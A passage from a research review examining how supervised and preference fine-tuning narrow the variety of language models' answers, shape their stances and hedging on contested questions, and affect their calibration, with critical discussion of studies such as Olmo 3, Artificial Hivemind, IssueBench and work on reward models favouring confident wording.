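SFT on the broader data made answers more varied again. The Instruct line started from the Think line's narrowed checkpoint and regained a median of 40% of the variety lost. DPO then removed more than a third of the Instruct line's remaining variety. It removed much less from the Think line, which had little left. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data, and they recommend drawing examples from many models instead of one or two. This explanation is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting points and preference data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

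The Think models did not regain the lost variety when the researchers made them answer without reasoning first. This suggests that the loss came from training rather than from the reasoning before each answer.

The RL-Zero result is less encouraging than it looks, since those models may have kept their variety largely because training changed their answers so little. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' answers to value questions over the base model's in 94% and 91% of comparisons, but preferred the RL-Zero models' answers in only 51% to 63%.

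Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. This calculation can't be done for questions about euthanasia, because they have no answer key to separate lost errors from lost views.

#### Value questions

For questions about values, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, the same collection Bhatia and colleagues used for their test questions. They measured how much the answers varied in meaning and used a classifier to estimate whether pairs of answers agreed or contradicted each other. A contradiction score of 1 means that agreement and contradiction are equally common, and a higher score means that contradiction is more common.

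| Checkpoint | Semantic variety | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 1.09 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.089 | 1.07 |
| Think, final | 0.091 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.141 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.096 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 0.95 |

Both lines lost 78% of their semantic variety on these prompts, mostly during SFT. By another of the study's measures, the base model's 16 answers were about as varied as 4.6 completely different ones, and the final models' answers were about as varied as 1.6. The wording became more varied over the same stages, so a user who asked twice might get much the same points in different words.

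The researchers conclude from the contradiction scores that the Instruct line's answers converged in stance as well as content, while the Think line's answers to the same question still contradicted each other. They couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence.

The evidence for a difference in stance is weak. Scores of 0.95 and 1.04 are both close to the neutral point, and both lines scored above 1 on the study's other set of prompts for value pluralism. The classifier also works on single sentences, so the researchers compared each sentence of one answer with the sentence in the same position in the other. Two essays that make the same points in a different order could therefore look unrelated. If the Instruct line converged in stance, it did so during SFT, since its score rose slightly during DPO.

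### Similar texts can take different stances

An embedding represents much more about a text than its stance. The sentences "Euthanasia should be legal because patients can decide for themselves" and "Euthanasia should not be legal because patients can be pressured into deciding" take opposite stances, but their embeddings are likely to be close together because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Two arguments in favour of euthanasia, one about personal freedom and the other about medical costs, could be further apart.

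Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much similarity comes just from answering the same prompt. They paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72 for these pairs and about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the difference in score between unrelated and identical texts.

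The Olmo 3 researchers used a different embedding model, so these exact figures don't apply to their results, but the same problem does. SFT teaches a base model to answer questions, which would make its outputs more alike even if the proportions of supporting and opposing answers stayed the same. A model that learned to write balanced essays would also produce similar texts, although each essay might contain more views than each earlier answer did.

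The opposite error is also possible. A model that came to support euthanasia in every answer could keep a high score for semantic variety if it gave many different reasons. The Olmo 3 researchers acknowledge both possibilities and say that their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost. Finding that out requires classifying the stance of each answer, as Bhatia and colleagues did. They found more neutral answers after SFT on WildChat, which is better evidence of converging stances than any embedding score.

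### Fine-tuning can also widen answers

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026, shows that SFT can leave them either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. For the invented stance distribution of 50% support, 30% oppose and 20% neutral, this is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. For the distribution after fine-tuning (10%, 10% and 80%), it is 0.66. The model's collision probability divided by people's is above 1 if the model's answers are too uniform and below 1 if they are too varied.

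The researchers derive a formula for the average difference between a fine-tuned model and the population it imitates:

model's collision probability − population's = variance + squared bias + 2 × (population shares · bias)

Here the bias is the average error in each answer's share over many training runs, and the dot means multiplying each share by its bias and summing. Variance always pushes a model's answers towards being more alike. Suppose people split 50/50 on a question and two training runs on small samples produce models that split 60/40 and 40/60. The two models average to the correct split, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

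The last term can have an effect in either direction. If people split 80/20 and a model has only reached 60/40, the model's collision probability is 0.52, compared with 0.68 for people. The model's answers are too varied because it hasn't yet learned how much people agree.

With enough data, both kinds of error should shrink. The researchers prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.10.

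They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, using people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to answer as a member. Before the new training, three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level, but training on small amounts of data made its answers more uniform, and its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

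In a coding experiment, both Qwen models initially wrote programs that differed more from one another than people's did, while both Gemma models' programs differed less. Training on people's programs moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

These results show that SFT doesn't inherently narrow the range of a model's answers, but they provide little evidence about preference fine-tuning. SFT on survey answers trains a model toward the population's own distribution, whereas more preference data would bring it closer to the exaggerated distribution that RLHF and DPO train toward. Like entropy, the collision probability doesn't depend on which side is in the majority, so a model can have a ratio of 1 and still disagree with people.

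### Similarity between different companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching between models adds less variety than one might expect. They took 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, these two models shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

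Schaeffer and colleagues object that these scores need a better baseline. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the original comparison with unrelated prompts suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* presents unrelated prompts only as a reference for the scale.

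Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and found that 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, and without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

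*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language, and the difference was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Most pairs of models were more alike than the human baseline of 0.657. Asking a second model therefore adds some variety, but typically less than asking a second person.

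None of these studies identifies the training stage responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote. Reward models could also contribute. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models' scores followed the average rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. If different developers' reward models have similar biases, their language models could learn to favour the same answer out of several that people like equally.

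Most of this evidence comes from creative and practical requests, and models that write similar slogans for phone cases may take different stances on euthanasia. Political tests are more direct evidence about stances, and they find that most chat models lean left. But models with the same average lean can still answer particular questions differently.

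## Balanced and hedged answers

A tuned model that gives much the same answer every time may have dropped some of the views it used to express, or it may now include several of them in each answer. In the second case, the answers vary less, but someone who asks only once sees more views than before.

### Are views lost or gathered into one answer?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that fine-tuning mostly combines views that the base model expressed in separate answers into a single answer, which reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 short questions on controversial topics and sampled five answers to each question from each model. GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's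 were "both". The chat model also took the same stance more consistently across its five answers, as measured by lower entropy.

The chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long. A sentence or two leaves little room for a second side, so some of the shift may reflect length. Without further training, the base model wrote longer and more consistent answers when the researchers gave it instructions and three sample answers. They conclude that fine-tuning brings out a way of answering that the base model already had. But the instructions asked for detailed answers and allowed the model to decline some controversial topics, so they weren't neutral.

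Lake and colleagues also looked for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. GPT-4 rated how fully each chat answer covered a base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that the chat answers covered least tended to be the least helpful, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning discards little of value.

That conclusion depends heavily on GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4 is a chat model trained on human preferences, and it may rate a one-sided answer as unhelpful partly because it is one-sided. Lake and colleagues reviewed a few of its ratings and generally agreed with the order, but this doesn't rule out the problem. In addition, the relationship they chart comes from a second dataset of 50 open-ended questions. Many of these ask for advice, on time management for example, where omitting useless tips needn't remove any political view.

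Their models are also old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023, and the open models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared base and tuned versions in eight newer families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. They asked the models for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings and collected 50 answers to each. To keep the base models' irrelevant text from counting as variety, they had GPT-5-mini extract the relevant keywords, which they then sorted into 48 topics.

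Some substantive topics appeared less often after tuning, including nuclear energy, socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems. Renewable energy appeared much more often. Its odds of appearing were about 45 times higher in the larger tuned models than in the base models, an increase that would take a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. Peter and colleagues found a similar pattern for poverty and homelessness, where universal basic income appeared more often and reform of landlordship less often.

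These results contradict the idea that only unhelpful content disappears. However, the prompts specified a single sentence, so the tuned models had no room to include several views. The study therefore measures which view a model gives when it can give only one. A model might include political reform in every long list of climate solutions but never name it as the best solution.

Combining views into one answer also loses their relative weight. If a base model supports euthanasia in 70 of 100 answers and opposes it in 30, a reader of all 100 can see which view is more common. The label "both" doesn't record this weighting, because it applies equally to an essay that gives each side three paragraphs and to one that gives the opponents a single sentence.

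A more direct test is to ask people whether an answer includes their view. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and grouped them by viewpoint on 60 questions. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective. The eight chat models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covered 39% of viewpoints on average. The best answers from all eight combined covered only 69%.

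This measure may underestimate how many views the answers contain. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that judging whether one person feels represented often favours an answer with a single stance over one with several. An opponent of euthanasia may find their argument in a balanced essay and still not feel represented by it. Even so, the low scores suggest that chat models don't set out the full range of opinion. Fine-tuning seems to put more views into each answer, but it leaves some out, and readers can't tell how common the included views are.

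### What changes inside a model

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning. Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republicans from Democrats. The probe defines a direction inside the model, and a text's partisan score is its position along that direction. Tam then gave 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to the base version and to the chat version, which Meta calls Instruct.

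The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the base model called the policy a disaster for the American people, while the Instruct model described what the policy would do. Tam reports that the Instruct model's output was neutral on all 84 prompts.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, and identified five that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. On the 84 prompts, these features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Tam concludes that the partisan structure remains in the model after fine-tuning.

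The narrower range of scores is difficult to interpret because Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model. The direction that separates the parties there may not separate them in the base model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Even the Instruct model's scores cluster around 0.17, on the Republican side, although its text is neutral. Tam attributes a small part of this to a feature for formal, numbered writing, whose strongest examples came mostly from Republicans. Tam found five political features among the 32,768 that the tool produced, but could have missed others.

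The comparison can't show which training stage caused the change. Tam often attributes it to RLHF, but also notes that Meta trained Llama 3.1 with SFT, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several sampled answers) and DPO, without reinforcement learning. SFT alone could have caused the change, since the largely neutral WildChat data had a similar effect on the models Bhatia and colleagues trained.

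### Why forced-choice and open questions disagree

Tam's finding of neutral output seems to conflict with the many political tests on which tuned models lean left. Tam attributes this to the tests, most of which make the model choose a side. If a model has to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more, it can't reply that there are arguments on both sides. Its choice may then be a poor guide to what it would write when free to qualify its answer.

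Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured how much forcing a choice affects models' answers. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, 10 had used prompts meant to force a choice.

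The researchers first gave ten models the options without requiring them to choose one. The most compliant model chose an option 76% of the time, while Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never did. They then read 100 of the answers that made no valid choice. The model said it could not express an opinion in 95 of them, argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22 and refused to answer in six. Forcing a choice therefore often replaces a discussion of both sides with an answer that takes one.

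Forced answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions when the researchers changed only a few words of the question. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when they asked for its "view".

In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model wrote short texts about each proposition, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the written one, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the opposite pattern on any proposition. The freedom to give a balanced answer can't explain these reversals, because the writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance.

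One likely cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement presented, which *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists among the known problems of multiple-choice tests. But the written format may have its own bias. Two of the researchers labelled 200 of the written answers by hand and classed 79% as disagreeing with the proposition. Open questions are closer to what users ask, but they don't reveal a "true" opinion that multiple choice hides.

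Later work has confirmed that format matters. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that a single run of the Political Compass Test gives an unreliable estimate of a model's position. The language, the wording of the instructions and the format of the answer options all changed the results for most models. Researchers still use the test partly because it requires little computation. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses millions of answers and explains that longer written ones would have required too much computation.

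The largest test with realistic requests suggests that Tam's explanation is incomplete. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 212 political issues with thousands of writing requests taken from real conversations, such as "write a blog about". The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from eight models and classified each on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue. GPT-4o-mini was neutral in most of its responses on 69 issues, but it consistently favoured one side on 111. A few of the issues, such as domestic violence, call for a one-sided answer, but most are politically contested. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were much closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than Republican voters, so the left lean also appears outside forced-choice tests.

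On 75 of the 111 issues, GPT-4o-mini's typical response strongly favoured one side but briefly mentioned the other. Under Lake and colleagues' labels, such a response might have counted as "both". The exact number is uncertain, because the classifier's most common error was confusing these responses with entirely one-sided ones.

The type of request probably explains much of the difference between this result and Tam's. A blog post or essay usually needs a thesis, but the Instruct model treated Tam's unfinished sentences as requests for an overview.

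Forced-choice results are also a poor guide to how a model affects its users. Aldahoul and colleagues measured models' positions with forced votes and survey answers, then had American voters discuss policy issues with some of the models. Voters' views moved towards a model's measured position when the researchers had told the model to argue for a side, but not detectably when it conversed naturally. Balanced answers in the natural conversations would explain the lack of a detectable shift, although one-sided text can also fail to persuade.

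Forced choices are still useful for showing what a model will do in a product that requires a verdict, such as a tool that labels comments as acceptable or not.

### Three behaviours called hedging

Researchers and users say a tuned model is "hedging" when it states uncertainty ("legalisation might increase pressure on disabled people"), presents several sides ("supporters stress autonomy, while opponents fear abuse"), or avoids taking a position ("as an AI, I have no opinion on euthanasia").

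Published scales often mix these behaviours or measure only one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measures how uncertain a model sounds by counting words such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", so an even-handed essay in confident prose would score zero. *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1 to 5 and treats opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty all as hedging. Its highest rating is for answers with no discernible position. A rise on this scale could therefore mean that a model has become more informative or more evasive.

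Stating uncertainty helps readers when the facts are uncertain and the wording shows which ones. It helps less on questions of values. For example, "It is unclear whether euthanasia should be legal" suggests that more research could settle the matter, but people disagree mainly because they value different things.

Presenting several sides helps someone who is undecided or wants to understand the dispute, but not a student who asked for the best case against euthanasia to use in a debate. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested how people on each side respond to balanced answers. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. The balanced answers gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that people can reasonably disagree. The table shows average approval of GPT-5.4's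 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that took their own side, and the two sides approved about equally. Balance lowered approval much more on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. Approval doesn't show that readers learned anything or that the arguments were accurate, but these results weaken the claim that balance satisfies nobody.

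A model can reasonably avoid taking a position if it still sets out the arguments, since many people want information without being told what to think. If it omits the arguments, the reader has nothing to reason with. A disclaimer doesn't guarantee balance. Röttger and colleagues read 100 answers and counted how many disclaimed any opinion and how many argued for only one side. Those counts imply that at least 17 answers did both. Such an answer can mislead more than an openly one-sided one, because the disclaimer makes it seem neutral.

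A single middle-of-the-road answer can also look neutral while omitting most views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to people in another study. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models, so it could be due to chance, but covering many viewpoints and seeming neutral are clearly different qualities.

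### False balance

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It often comes from a journalist's wish to be fair. Giving both sides suits questions of opinion but misleads readers about facts anyone can check.

The shift towards "both" that Lake and colleagues observed is an improvement only on questions where more than one answer is reasonable. Their controversial questions include whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. A model that moves from "no" to "both" on that question gives a worse answer, yet its measured level of Overton pluralism rises.

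Many contested questions include factual ones, such as how many people have used an existing euthanasia law. An answer that gives two sides to every point may suggest that these facts are in dispute too.

Giving views equal space can also mislead on pure questions of value, by suggesting that opinion is evenly divided. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, while about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. An answer that gave each of these two views a paragraph would cover two of the six viewpoints and about two thirds of participants, but it would make a rare view look as common as the majority's.

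That doesn't mean the majority's arguments should always get more space, because popularity is not evidence that a moral view is right. An answer can give two arguments equal space and include how many people accept each. The views it lists should also be ones that people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring both coverage (the share of people's views that the answer includes) and validity (the share of the answer's views that people hold). If people hold five views on euthanasia and a model lists three of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. A model trained only for coverage could raise its score by inventing positions.

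Some evidence suggests that tuned models can resist false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three models became more even-handed about scientific findings when the user expressed scepticism, and that the Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often. Balance is less dependable on questions of opinion. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) finds that models tended to avoid a direct yes or no on abortion and LGBT rights, but on other opinion topics they often gave only the arguments for the answer they had chosen.

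## Confidence after fine-tuning, on facts and on values

A phrase such as "I think" helps readers only if a model uses it more often when it is likely to be wrong. On factual questions, researchers can check this against an answer key, and most have found that tuned models are more confident than their accuracy justifies. They disagree about which training stage causes this. Contested questions have no answer key, so it isn't clear what well-placed confidence would mean.

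### Calibration error

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 should be correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculate it in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* by sorting answers into ten ranges of confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its range.

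As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence is always either 90% or 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10, or 13 points. Comparing only the model's average confidence (78%) with its overall accuracy (73%) would suggest an error of five points, because overconfidence in one range would partly cancel underconfidence in the other.

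A model can have a low calibration error without knowing much. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. It is right 25% of the time, so its calibration error is zero.

Researchers also mean different things by confidence. Some measure the probability a model gives to an answer option, some ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and others look at wording such as "I'm certain". A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

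### Option probabilities before and after tuning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Models that had been through RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

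The temperature divides the logarithm of the odds between any two options. If a model gives one option 97% and the other 3%, a temperature of 2.5 turns this into about 80% and 20%. The options keep their order, so the model's accuracy when it picks its top option doesn't change. A single temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's preferences rather than scrambled them. But Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

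The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which charts the model's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Confidence closely matched accuracy in the base model, but much less closely after post-training. Lost knowledge can't easily explain this, since the base and RLHF versions did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, and the RLHF version was much better at rejecting popular misconceptions. OpenAI charted the model only before and after post-training, so the results don't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the change.

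Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, and attributed the loss of calibration to SFT. They trained LLaMA 7B for three epochs on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They then tested its calibration on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. Calibration generally worsened, especially with Alpaca and with longer training. They suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are so alike. Adding PPO, using comparisons ranked by GPT-4, did not make calibration significantly worse.

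That result doesn't rule out that RLHF makes models overconfident. The researchers ran PPO with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage, so it may have done the same during PPO. They also started PPO from a model that three epochs of training on Alpaca had already made overconfident.

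*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives evidence to the contrary. It compares three models from one Mistral 7B lineage: the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper measures confidence by the meaning of an answer rather than by an option letter, so wording the same answer differently doesn't count as uncertainty.

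Its explanation is that base training and SFT both use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in its data. DPO's loss lacks this property, and minimizing it exaggerates even modest majorities among raters.

This needn't contradict the earlier experiment, where SFT harmed calibration, because results from a small, repetitive dataset generalize poorly. Zhu and colleagues found that one epoch on OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU and that further epochs made it worse, which looks like overfitting. On this reading, SFT harms calibration when the data is narrow or training goes on too long, whereas preference fine-tuning tends to harm it even with good data.

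How much harm a study finds also depends on its method. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. Tuning sometimes reduced the ordinary calibration error, as it did for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. They then used the static calibration error, which also checks the probabilities of options the model did not choose. When they used this measure and read confidence from the option letters, tuning increased the error for every model on every task.

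Oh and Hwang settled on the stricter analysis after looser ones gave mixed results, so "every model on every task" is less decisive than it sounds. But they had a good reason to use the probabilities of the answer letters. When the options are "2.2×10¹¹ kg" and "2.2×10¹⁴ kg", the full texts are so similar that their probabilities are little guide to which one the model favours. The damage also varied in size, with OLMo 7B showing the largest relative increase on every task and Qwen2 72B the smallest. They attribute this stable ranking to differences in developers' data and methods, although the Qwen model was also the largest of the seven.

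### Repairing calibration

More recent work tries to repair calibration after preference fine-tuning. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO exaggerate a model's preferences, and that this carries over to multiple choice, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They fine-tuned four open chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using an ordinary SFT loss on the correct letter. The table compares the calibration error, in percentage points, of the original models with the error after a temperature adjustment and after this fine-tuning.

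| Model | Similar questions: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New test: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning worked better than adjusting the temperature for all four models on questions similar to their training questions. On a new set of school science questions, it was clearly better for two models and slightly worse for the other two. Accuracy rose in every case, and GPT-4 rated the models' answers to general prompts about as highly as before.

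The researchers call poor calibration a universal problem of preference-tuned models, but they chose these four models for their poor calibration and passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent.

They also show that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Training on the text of the questions as well as the answers raised the accuracy of three models to between 83% and 85%, but their calibration error was 9 to 10 points, even with a penalty for miscalibration. In a separate test, a model trained on that penalty alone drifted towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

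*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes another approach, which uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing either model's weights. The paper warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

These methods don't carry over easily to contested questions. Fine-tuning on the correct letter is not possible when a question has no agreed correct answer. Temperature scaling needs only one number, but a value fitted to a model's errors in science may not suit its answers about euthanasia. Even a perfect correction to the option probabilities would leave the same option ranked first, and a user who reads one written answer never sees those probabilities.

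### How training rewards a confident manner

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Models trained only with SFT gave a range of ratings, while versions further trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

To find out why, the researchers gave reward models pairs of identical answers, with a confidence rating between 7 and 10 added to one copy and between 0 and 3 added to the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. When the two answers differed, attaching the high rating to the worse one made the reward models score it above the better one much more often. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models had probably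 learned to reward some other sign of confidence and generalised from that.

The effect of ordinary PPO on calibration is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it made calibration worse than SFT alone, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt. For Mistral, when it answered without reasoning first, PPO raised the error on five of six datasets, but by less than two points each time.

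A model can become better calibrated even as its stated confidence rises, if its answers improve enough. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74% during PPO, and its calibration error fell from 44 points to 26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98.5% before and 99.6% after. Its confidence had little room to rise, so the increase in accuracy narrowed the gap between the two.

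Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters preferred and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during PPO:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

The first "reward" is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, and the rating runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below, the same rating subtracts 0.8 points. On the common-sense questions, the Llama model's calibration error was 4.6 points with this method, compared with 17.3 with ordinary PPO.

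The formula uses the reward as a stand-in for correctness, which is reasonable for mathematics but risky for questions of value. If a reward model gives above-average scores to answers that favour euthanasia, the formula trains the language model to state high confidence when supporting euthanasia and low confidence when opposing it. A mild bias in the reward model would then affect how confidently the language model answers as well as which side it takes.

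#### Plain, emphatic and hedged wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how models express confidence in ordinary language. They divided phrases into strengtheners ("I'm 100% certain") and weakeners ("I'm not sure, maybe"). In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. When nine chat models were asked in many ways to show their certainty or explain their reasoning, 47% of their answers containing strengtheners were wrong.

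They then gave an open reward model replies to questions about capital cities, worded in 30 different ways.

| Wording | Average reward score |
|---|---|
| Plain ("It's Nouakchott") | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

The reward model therefore penalised hedging heavily, but it also scored emphatic replies well below plain ones. The human comparisons in its training data show a similar order with much smaller differences. Raters chose emphatic and hedged text each about 9% less often than plain text, and hedged text about 8% less often than emphatic text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters dislike hedging but do not favour emphasis.

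By the usual formula for converting scores into choices, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that a rater would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. The raters' actual preference was much weaker. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because texts in the training data differ in many ways besides wording. But if the reward model did turn a slight dislike of hedging into near certainty, that would fit other evidence that reward models exaggerate incidental features of style.

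Removing hedges matters because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, 25 people decided whether to rely on a fictional AI agent after seeing only the opening words of its reply. They relied on plain or emphatic openings about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10%.

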